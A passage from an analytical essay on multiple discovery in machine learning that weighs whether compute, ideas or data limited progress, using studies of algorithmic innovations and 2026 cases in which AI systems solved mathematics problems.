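In *Single Headed Attention RNN*, Merity (2019) imagined a world in which those researchers had never published. He doubted that progress would have stalled until somebody rebuilt the transformer, and thought it would have continued in another direction. To show that another direction existed, he improved a recurrent network on a single graphics chip in about a day and tested how well it predicted Wikipedia text, measured in bits per character (lower is better).

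| Model | Attention | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merity's recurrent network | None | 1.330 |
| Merity's recurrent network | One unit | 1.076 |
| Merity's recurrent network | One unit in each of four layers | 1.068 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 160 units | 1.06 |
| Sparse Transformer, 30 layers | 240 units | 0.99 |

The recurrent network came close to a transformer of similar size, though not to the best one. But it needed attention to do so, and Merity had also borrowed and modified the transformer's large inner layer, so the experiment was not a clean test of how well the field would have done without the transformer. It was also far too small to show whether the design would have kept improving with thousands of times more compute, the scale at which transformers did so well.

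Merity's thought experiment does show that the rediscovery rate, h, doesn't account for how good the available substitutes were. If nobody else would have found the transformer for ten years, h would be 0.1, but the field would not have been ten years behind. Researchers would have used the next best design, and the loss would have been the difference between the two. A singleton can therefore have a small effect on progress if a good substitute was available.

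### How many multiples are there?

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) is the most direct attempt to count repeated inventions in the field. It lists 14 features of network design that were each invented three to five times by different research groups working on different applications. Five of them were invented five times: attention, normalization, gating (which controls what signals pass through a network), positional encoding (which tells a network where each item sits in a sequence) and contrastive learning, the approach behind CLIP.

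Under a stricter test, which required different applications and no shared authors, the counts for attention, normalization and gating fell to four each. Spiro concedes that even these are upper bounds, because machine learning researchers attend the same conferences and read preprints from other areas. He argues that designs recur because only a few solve a given problem well, but shared reading could produce the same counts.

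The list also can't be used to work out how often features are reinvented, because it includes only those with at least three inventors, and we don't know how many others had one or two. Its features are broad, too. Attention is one of the most often reinvented features on the list, while the transformer, a particular way of using attention, may have had only one inventor.

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite GoogLeNet and VGG, two image-recognition networks from September 2014, as similar methods that teams developed independently and in parallel. The preprints appeared 13 days apart, and both networks had competed in that year's ImageNet contest. Both showed that networks with around 20 layers beat the shallower ones of the time. But VGG stacked small filters of a single size, while GoogLeNet ran filters of several sizes side by side, so whether they were the same discovery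 again depends on how generally they are described.

Nobody appears to have published a census of multiples in machine learning like Hill and Stein's for protein structures. Such a census would miss the repeated failures that most concern Karl and colleagues. They argue that researchers rarely publish methods that fail to beat existing ones, so other groups unknowingly try the same methods and fail again.

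## Whether compute, ideas or data was the scarce input

The pattern of who discovered what, and when, would depend on whether compute, ideas or data was scarce. Dates alone are rarely enough to identify the scarce input, so it helps to set out the pattern expected from each shortage before looking at any case.

### What each bottleneck predicts

If compute was the bottleneck, researchers would have tried the right ideas early and got poor results. The same ideas would have started to work, with few changes, once the hardware was fast enough, and the people who got that hardware first would have made the discoveries.

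If ideas were the scarce input, results were cheap and feasible for years before anyone found them. A researcher today could run the decisive experiment on machines and data from long before the discovery. Singletons, discoveries made by only one person or group, should be common, because the discovery comes when one person happens to think of the method, and that person may have a very small budget.

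If data was the bottleneck, we would expect discoveries to cluster after a dataset appears, and the successful methods to be mostly old ones that run on hardware people already had. We would also expect a company that keeps a dataset to itself to be the one that makes the discoveries.

The predictions of the three explanations overlap. Companies with the most chips also employ many of the best researchers and own a lot of data, so a discovery at one of them is consistent with a shortage of compute, ideas or data. The most distinctive sign that ideas were scarce is a result that needed few chips and little data but that nobody found for years, since a lack of either can't explain the delay.

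### A cheap multiple, a costly one and a late discovery

Two teams published the variational autoencoder 27 days apart. It needed only hours of computing on a single processor, and the handwritten digits the teams used had been public since the 1990s. Neither compute nor data was scarce, so the wait of more than two years for the discovery is consistent with a shortage of ideas. But if ideas had been scarce throughout, we would expect only one team to make the discovery, and at least three did. Ideas were therefore probably scarce for only part of the wait.

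CLIP and ALIGN, which appeared 37 days apart, were expensive projects in which OpenAI and Google reached an old goal by working at a much larger scale. This is consistent with compute having been the scarce input. It is almost as consistent with data having been scarce, because each company had just assembled a huge new collection of captioned images. But the Instagram project of 2018 had enough chips and pictures and lacked CLIP's efficient training method, so the discovery seems to have needed compute, data and ideas. The record doesn't show which of the three arrived last.

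The correction of the scaling laws was the late discovery, and it took 26 months. The experiments in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper used about 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly a third of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the scarce input was ideas, or at least attention. However, the original and corrected recipes give nearly the same results for small models. The mistake wasted much compute only as training budgets grew, so compute may have affected when people had a reason to look.

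### How little a single multiple shows

A small calculation shows how far a multiple should shift an opinion about the bottleneck. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose we pick a discovery in advance and think it equally likely that compute, ideas or data held it up. Suppose also that the chance of two groups publishing within three months of each other is 30% if the bottleneck was compute, 30% if it was data and 20% if it was ideas. Two groups then do publish within three months. Bayes' rule gives

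P(compute | multiple) = (0.30 × ⅓) / (0.30 × ⅓ + 0.30 × ⅓ + 0.20 × ⅓) = 37.5%

The probability of a compute bottleneck has risen by about four percentage points. Two further facts change the picture much more. The experiments turn out to have run on one ordinary processor, which has a 5% chance if compute was scarce and a 50% chance otherwise. The dataset turns out to have been public for many years, which has a 5% chance if data was scarce and a 50% chance otherwise. Treating the facts as independent gives the following probabilities:

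| After learning that | Compute | Ideas | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing yet) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two groups published within three months | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| The experiments ran on one processor | 6% | 38% | 57% |
| The dataset was many years old | 12% | 77% | 12% |

If we did not know about the second group, the last row would give ideas 83% instead of 77%. Almost all of the change in the percentages comes from what the experiments needed, and very little from how many groups ran them.

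If the chance of a multiple under an ideas bottleneck were 35% instead of 20%, the coincidence would be evidence that ideas were the scarce input. I don't see how to rule that out, since a good new paper can lead several groups to start work at once.

Additional multiples strengthen the evidence only slowly. With the original numbers, each one multiplies the odds that compute rather than ideas was the scarce input by 1.5, so it takes six to move from even odds to more than ten to one. This calculation assumes that the multiples are independent, and cases that share a conference deadline or an influential paper are not. No number of multiples would distinguish compute from data, because a multiple is equally likely here whichever of the two was scarce.

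This reasoning applies only to a discovery chosen before knowing whether it was a multiple. A discovery taken from a list of famous pairs was certain to be one, so the coincidence shouldn't change the probabilities.

### What 36 innovations cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used in the experiments behind 36 innovations that went into training two openly released language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. (This is not the Barnett who co-wrote the essay on the technology tree.) For each innovation, he estimated the total operations used to train all the models in the original paper. Where he could, he also recorded the speed of the hardware.

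| Innovation | Year | Operations in the original paper | Compared with the transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byte-pair encoding (splitting text into tokens) | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.2 times |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 16 times |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 2,600 times |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | 9,600 times |

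Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed many chips for a short time. Among the rest, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. The computation chips provided per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

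Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under a limit on compute. He found that about half would have been possible with total operations capped at the level used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half with hardware capped at eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many university groups could afford. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

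This is decent evidence that compute didn't limit the discovery of many useful methods, though it is weaker for recent ones. All eight innovations dated 2024 used more operations than GPT-2's training did, and the catalog has no hardware figures for any of them. Barnett expects that, if the trends continue, the median innovation that needs significant compute will use 10²⁴ operations by 2028.

The catalog's compute figures may be too low or too high as measures of what each innovation required. Papers leave out most failed experiments, so finding a method took more compute than the catalog shows. But researchers also tend to use the compute they have, whether or not they need it. The experiments in the Chinchilla paper used 10²³ operations, yet later researchers found the source of the disagreement with much smaller models. The growth in compute per innovation is therefore poor evidence that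 ideas now require more of it. That growth was also slower than the growth of training runs, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts at four to five times a year, so the experiments behind a typical innovation have been getting smaller relative to the largest models.

DeepSeek does not fit well with the prediction that discoveries go to whoever has the hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares its V3 model, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a Llama 3.1 model that took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about as well or worse. US export controls had limited DeepSeek's supply of chips, yet the company itself developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3. The shortage may have pushed its researchers toward methods that save compute. They still had a lot of compute by ordinary standards,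 since testing one of those methods took 1.6 × 10²³ operations.

### Gains that grow with scale

Compute has a much larger role in studies of what makes finished models better. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined how scores on a broad multiple-choice test varied with training compute, release date and developer across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold.

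Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation. Even within a single company, and allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. So knowing how to train a model mattered a great deal, but the leading companies increased their compute so much that it outweighed everything else. These results show how those companies improved their models, but not what limited their research. They may have bought chips because the return was predictable and no one knew how to buy good ideas, which would have been worth more.

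An earlier estimate found that the compute language models needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by removing the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains together predicted a total gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before the transformer, but the measured gain was only 7.9 times.

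They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. To reach a fairly poor score, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the budgets of 2023, the trend gives the following breakdown:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
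| --- | --- | --- |
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's scaling advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, the shares in the last column are calculated from their logarithms, which add. Two changes account for 88% of the total, and both help more when researchers have more compute. Gundlach and colleagues think that, at small scales, methods may have improved more slowly than hardware.

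The 352 figure is a bold extrapolation. The LSTMs in the experiments had at most about 20 million parameters, and *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, points out that the trend is extended around five orders of magnitude beyond the largest scale tested. A slightly different slope would change the figure a lot, and better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. The total also falls short of the original 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. I trust the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale more than I trust the 88% figure.

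Yet the transformer, possibly a singleton, came from experiments that used among the least compute in Barnett's catalog, and the Chinchilla correction was the late discovery described above. So the two changes that needed the most compute to show their benefits both seem to have been limited by a shortage of ideas.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it for AI research. They assumed that research effort F depends on research compute K and the number of staff H in this way:

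F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company short of one can make good progress with more of the other. When σ is close to 0, they are near-perfect complements, like left and right shoes. The difference is enormous if one input grows alone. With equal weights and fixed compute, ten times as many researchers would have these effects:

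| σ | Research effort |
| --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times as much |
| 1 | 3.2 times as much |
| 0.1 | 1.08 times as much |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used the fact that computation became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that minimizes its costs will respond according to

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If companies shifted strongly toward compute as it became cheaper, σ is high. Data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014–2024 gave σ = 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like good substitutes.

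But a fixed amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments as models get larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version whose input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, but companies still spent more on them. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that experiments and labor are near-perfect complements.

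The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a researcher needs computation in general or experiments near the frontier. The data are also poor, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and staff counts that include people who don't do research. Nobody had published figures for research compute over time, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024.

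The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute especially weakens the second estimate, because it means the number of frontier experiments never changes. The second regression also controls for training compute, which leaves only headcount to explain, so the result is weak evidence of how companies traded researchers against experiments. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, which makes the ratio of research to training compute nine to one instead of one to three. They call the attempt to measure substitution inconclusive, which seems right.

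### The 0.8 for labor

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, seem to give a much firmer answer. They use the formula

Y = A K^0.2 L^0.8

where Y is the output of AI research, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant jobs and A is productivity. The exponents are elasticities of output. They mean that 1% more people would raise output by about 0.8%, while 1% more computing power would raise it by about 0.2%. (These are different from σ, which is fixed at 1 in any formula of this kind.) By this measure, the bottleneck is people.

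Douglas and Verstyuk based the 0.8 on US research and development organizations, not on data about AI. They found that payroll makes up about 80% of the value added by these organizations, and used that share for AI. Under standard assumptions, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, because a company keeps moving money from one input to another until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount to output.

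Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same reasoning to AI companies and got nearly the reverse. They guessed that compute makes up 59–75% of research spending at a leading laboratory, which implies an elasticity of about 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for researchers. The two estimates differ mainly because AI companies spend a far larger share of their budgets on computing than the average research organization does. Ho and Whitfill's estimate seems more accurate for research on large models, though it too relies on guesses about the companies' spending.

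Elasticity measures how much output would rise with one more percent of an input, so labor could have a high elasticity and still have contributed little to past growth if the workforce grew slowly. Douglas and Verstyuk think compute drove most of the growth, because computing power grew much faster than the workforce. If computing power doubles every two years and has an exponent of 0.2, it doubles output every ten years on its own, which is about how often the numbers of AI papers and patents doubled. Their index of performance on machine learning tests doubled every two and a half to three years. The formula can match that too if the compute devoted to AI doubled every six months, as the compute used to train milestone models did from 2010 to 2022.

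### Cheap to find, costly to confirm

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the compute needed to find an idea, to confirm that it works in large models, and to run models large enough to benefit from it. The transformer took little compute to find, so Barnett's catalog is right to class it as an idea that needed little. Gundlach and colleagues are also right to count it as a gain that depended on compute, because it most helped people with huge budgets.

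The compute used to confirm ideas at large scale is the hardest to see from outside. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. If only one promising idea in ten survives, a company has to run ten large tests to find it, and the published paper describes one. A company adopting somebody else's idea may also want to retest it. Barnett's catalog lists a training method called fill-in-the-middle, whose original paper used 6.6 × 10²² operations. DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10²² operations to check it. Researchers can avoid some of this large-scale testing by extrapolating from a series of smaller models. How well that works largely determines which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is closer to the truth.

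Some ideas look useless until models get bigger. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, it was tested mostly on small models that had memory to spare. It became important a few years later, once models had grown. If compute is the bottleneck, we should expect old ideas to become useful as hardware improves. In this case, though, compute delayed the idea's use, not its discovery.

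Josephson's team found, in a survey and some small tests, that three improvements that help at any scale were together worth a factor of 3.5, while the transformer was worth a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues, but it isn't really a second confirmation, because the transformer dominates both results and Josephson's team tested only one small model size.

Two groups can publish the same idea in the same month if it takes little compute to develop, even when only a few companies are able to test whether it matters. Those companies often keep the results to themselves, so the published record contains many simultaneous discoveries of ideas but very few simultaneous confirmations. If compute mainly limits confirmation, counting papers will not reveal that limit.

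### Data as a limit

Most of the measurements above leave data out or mix it with something else. Mertens and colleagues include good datasets in each company's "secret sauce", and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. But in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that better data is responsible for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Companies also pay as if data were scarce. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it.

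The best measurement is in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026). Patel and Han chose a public training recipe and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the different combinations of recipe and text, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, while updating the recipe over the same period helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so the better text helped with old recipes as well as new ones.

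The models were tiny, trained with a quarter of the compute of the original transformer experiments, and the result may not hold for large ones. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they can't absorb much, while large models do better with more text even if it is worse. They also note that many recipe improvements are meant to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small tests can't measure. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, which found that most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, though it reported a tenfold gain for its own new collection.

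Even if the factor of 12 is right, the scarce input looks more like ideas about data than data that people had to wait for. Most of the collections were different selections from the same archive of web pages, so the pages were mostly available already. The later collections were better largely because researchers had learned how to choose pages, for example by training a program to predict which ones would improve a model.

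Reinforcement learning works only if a model sometimes gets the right answer, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Millidge thinks it began to work for language models largely because better training data had made them good enough to start succeeding. That would help explain why two companies produced reasoning models at about the same time, in January 2025. But the effect of better data is hard to separate from the effect of larger models, and nobody seems to have tested the explanation by applying a 2025 training method to a model built on older data.

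There is little evidence on whether data limits research today. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what AI companies spend on data over time. There also seems to be no study of whether simultaneous discoveries in machine learning cluster after new datasets are released, although this prediction would be the easiest to check from public dates.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses argument rather than measurement to distinguish three kinds of data shortage. A company may need more data of a kind it already has, better examples of skills its data already covers, or data on a skill its data doesn't cover at all. Filtering the web helps with quality but can't supply examples of work that nobody has recorded. Forethought also points out that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, whereas each experiment needs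 its own compute. A data shortage could therefore hold back finished models for years but slow the search for new methods much less.

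## When AI systems make the same discovery at the same time

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In at least three cases, two groups announced the same result, or closely related ones, within a day of each other. The groups have said which models they used and roughly when they started, so we can check how independent each pair was and what had changed shortly before their discoveries.

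### Two users of one model

Unclonable encryption relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The aim is to encrypt a message so that an eavesdropper can't turn the ciphertext into two versions that can both be read with the key. By 2026, the known schemes were either inefficient or secure only under extra assumptions.

That July, two preprints described an efficient scheme that needs no such assumptions. As Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, one was by Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and the other by Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two University of California campuses. All three credited the core ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released.

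| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord set out the modern form of the problem |
| About 2024 | Ragavan tries to solve it and fails |
| July 2026 | Ragavan and Sahai hear a speaker raise it at the Simons Institute in Berkeley |
| Later that month | Both papers go to the same preprint server, three hours apart |

Ragavan let the model work for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system from UCLA that helps models propose and criticize solutions. Neither side seems to have known of the other's proof until both were finished. Ragavan sent his proof to a friend, who was in a meeting with Ananth and had just heard about the other proof.

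They got the question from the same talk and the main ideas from the same model, though, so they were not fully independent discoverers. Ragavan's earlier failure is more informative than the three-hour gap. He already knew the question but couldn't answer it, which suggests that he had needed the new model, although the surrounding mathematics may also have advanced. Ananth told Hall that when somebody mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". If many researchers do this, one talk can lead to several attempts in the same week.

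### A rumor about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a well-behaved flow can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid moves infinitely fast. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for its solution since 2000. The simpler Euler equations describe a fluid without friction, and researchers often work on both.

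Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed an unusual way to construct a flow with a singularity, by combining an infinite sequence of flows that have none. In their examples, an outside force pushes the fluid. By 2023 they had produced a singularity in a version of the Euler equations, but only with an irregular force, and the prize requires a smooth one.

Two efforts overcame this obstacle in 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, did it for the Euler equations, and OpenAI did it for Navier–Stokes.

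| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-August | Begin to advance quickly after most of a year of slow progress | |
| August 22 | Have a computer-checked proof for Euler | |
| September 1 | | Starts work after hearing rumors |
| September 6 | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI researchers | Tells Buckmaster about its own result |
| September 7, just before midnight | Announce results for Euler and related equations | |
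| September 8, morning | | Announces its proof for Navier–Stokes |

OpenAI used agents, copies of a model that work on a task with little supervision. Nearly 100 of them worked on Euler for about 50 hours. About 10,000 then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If these stages ran one after another, they took six and a half days, nearly all the time between September 1 and the announcement. The Navier–Stokes run alone equals about 100 years of work by a single agent, and it cost several million dollars.

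OpenAI agrees that rumors prompted the effort. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman says, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The company denies looking at the pair's user data, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied prompting the models with the pair's prompts or proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Bubeck as saying that the model solved Euler by completely different means but used a method similar to the pair's for Navier–Stokes. Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", which is hard to reconcile with Bubeck's description of the Navier–Stokes proof.

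Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from his and his collaborators' work, and whether private material they had entered into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part. His first question has some merit because most specialists were using computer simulations to look for singularities, and few used Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. But the two had published that method, so OpenAI's agents could have found it without a leak.

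The result for the Euler equations is the only one that both sides reached. So far, only one side has the result for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI concedes priority on Euler to Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had their proof at least ten days before OpenAI began, although the announcements came 12 hours apart. Buckmaster and Alpöge had meant to spend longer on the write-up but rushed it out after word of the proof reached OpenAI.

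The rumor that somebody had solved Millennium Prize problems was also wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not. If OpenAI's account is right, the rumor gave it no mathematics, only a reason to spend several million dollars on the remaining problems that week. This is the clearest known example of the one-bit hint that Lipton described, and the hint worked even though it was false. Because the rumor influenced OpenAI, the case is poor evidence about what the company would have done without Buckmaster and Alpöge.

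### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each involving up to three on-off switches, and the task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets them all. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every method of solving such problems takes time that grows exponentially with the number of switches in the worst case.

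OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations on October 26, 2026. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that each company's model had found its algorithm on October 16.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1999 | Impagliazzo and Paturi propose the hypothesis |
| October 6, 2026 | OpenAI releases AI results on 372 other open problems |
| October 16 | Models at OpenAI and Anthropic each find a faster algorithm |
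| October 25 | Date on OpenAI's manuscript |
| October 26 | Both companies publish, and Shiva Kintali posts a simplified version of OpenAI's proof |
| Late November | Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have posted an elementary proof |

Public accounts don't establish whether either company knew what the other was doing. Voss (2026) writes in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that they worked without coordination, but gives no evidence. The shared publication date is weak evidence either way because, according to Novaknown, OpenAI's first version was unreadable and a team spent ten days rewriting it. That was long enough for news of the result to spread and for either company to time its release. A leak is less likely to explain the shared discovery date, since one company would have had to hear about the other's algorithm and find its own within hours.

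The two papers also give the same running time:

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent is n, the number of switches, times a factor that shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the time eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. But the factor shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.97 for a million switches and still about 0.08 for 10^10000.

An exact match on such an odd expression suggests that the two models found similar constructions, but doesn't prove it. The computer-checked version of OpenAI's proof has a slightly slower time, with log log n squared, and Novaknown notes that the faster time comes from the October 25 manuscript. OpenAI may have improved its bound late, or the slower bound may have been easier to formalize.

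According to Kintali's abstract, quoted in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), OpenAI's proof reduces the problem to cases with relatively few conditions, limits how often each switch appears in them, and then uses techniques called spectral replacement and rational interpolation. If Anthropic's algorithm works the same way, the models probably found the same idea. Otherwise, the hypothesis could be disproved in more than one way.

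The constant-rate model, which assumes that each company had the same chance of finding an algorithm every day, helps show how surprising the shared date is. If each company's average wait was a year, the chance that the second would finish within a day of the first is 0.3%. With an average wait of a month, the chance is 3%, and with three days it is 28%. So either the problem had become so easy that a model would solve it within days of trying, or something led both companies to try in the same week. OpenAI's release on October 6 might have prompted them by showing that long-standing problems could be solved. Selection also plays some part, since AI systems solved hundreds of problems that year and people wrote about the coincidences.

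The amount of work suggests that the problem was easy. Anthropic says its model needed 14 million output tokens and no human input. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced math* that an average result in OpenAI's October 6 release took between 1 and 20 million tokens, worth $100 to $1,000. By that estimate, refuting a 27-year-old hypothesis took about as much computing as an average result in the release, not counting any failed attempts.

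Later proofs suggest that people could have refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) much earlier. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Mazor and Pass call their 18-page argument "elementary and self-contained". They had the main ideas themselves, though they relied heavily on ChatGPT to explore definitions and formalize sketches. A short proof is far easier to find once the answer is known. Still, an elementary proof needed no machine or dataset that researchers lacked in 1999, so they probably lacked an idea. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger one. That probably discouraged people from looking for a counterexample, much as Kaplan's scaling laws discouraged people from checking how large a language model should be.

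### The model as a common cause

We can write the rediscovery rate for a problem of this kind as

h = r × p

where r is the number of serious attempts per year and p is the chance that each succeeds. A new model can raise p for thousands of problems on the day it comes out, without changing how many people are trying. With invented numbers, the effect looks like this:

| Problem | Attempts per year | Chance each succeeds | Expected wait |
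| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well known, before the new model | 20 | 0.1% | 50 years |
| Well known, after it | 20 | 25% | 2.4 months |
| Obscure, after it | 0.1 | 25% | 40 years |

A well-known problem gets solved soon after models become capable enough to solve it, so two groups may easily finish at about the same time. An obscure problem stays unsolved until someone asks a model to work on it. Under these conditions, research is limited by a shortage of ideas about which problems to choose.

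The dates in 2026 fit this fairly well. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced the core of both cryptography proofs within weeks of its release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Anthropic's Claude, when their slow progress sped up in mid-August. One new model may therefore have contributed to a cluster of results in unrelated fields, though we don't know which model was decisive for Euler. OpenAI used a still stronger internal model on Navier–Stokes and solved it within a week of deciding to try.

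The formula treats each attempt as a separate draw, which is doubtful when everybody uses the same model. Suppose ten groups give it the same problem, and p is 25%. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, somebody solves the problem 94% of the time, and 80% of solved problems have more than one solver. But p would also be 25% if the model always solved a quarter of problems and never solved the rest. Then somebody solves the problem only 25% of the time, and every solved problem has ten solvers. Dependence on one model can therefore reduce the number of discoveries while increasing the share that are multiples, as crowding did among Price's apple pickers.

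Choosing the right problem also limits research less than the table implies, at least when somebody has already written the problems down. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 such problems before the October 6 release. At $100 to $1,000 each, trying them all would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, if failures cost as much as successes. A company with that budget doesn't need good taste to find the solvable ones. OpenAI got results on 372, and Leech and colleagues say the company counts 63% of those as full solutions, or about 6% of the original list. So for most of the list, the model's ability was still the limit.

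Human judgment probably matters more when an attempt costs millions, as the Navier–Stokes attempt did, or when nobody has yet stated the question. Promising approaches can also be scarce. Both AI efforts depended on an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed for years while most of the field worked on other things.

### Two kinds of dependence

Rival companies train their models on many of the same papers, and rumors pass quickly between the companies. One objection, then, is that two such systems making the same discovery provide little independent evidence.

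This is right about bottlenecks. Two successes with the same model are hardly better evidence than one that a result was ready to be found, and we would have learned almost as much about the missing input from the cryptography case if Ragavan had worked alone. Successes with two rival models are somewhat better evidence, particularly if they used different methods, as Bubeck says OpenAI and the other two did on Euler.

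A shared cause matters less for whether a particular discoverer was needed. The results from Ragavan and Ananth's group had a shared cause, but neither needed the other. Without Ragavan's work, the result would still have appeared the same day. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes depended on Buckmaster and Alpöge because it began with a rumor about them. Without them, it might have started much later or on a different problem. A shared model makes its individual users more replaceable, but when a rumor prompts a second group to start, the first group can look replaceable even though the second group's work depended on it.

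When researchers use the same model, their discoveries also depend on its developer. If OpenAI had never released GPT-5.6, both cryptography proofs would have needed another source of ideas. The refutations of October 16 suggest that a rival developer could sometimes have supplied that source at almost the same time, but they are a single case, and we don't know how many of the 372 problems Anthropic's models could also have solved.

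### Proofs and experiments

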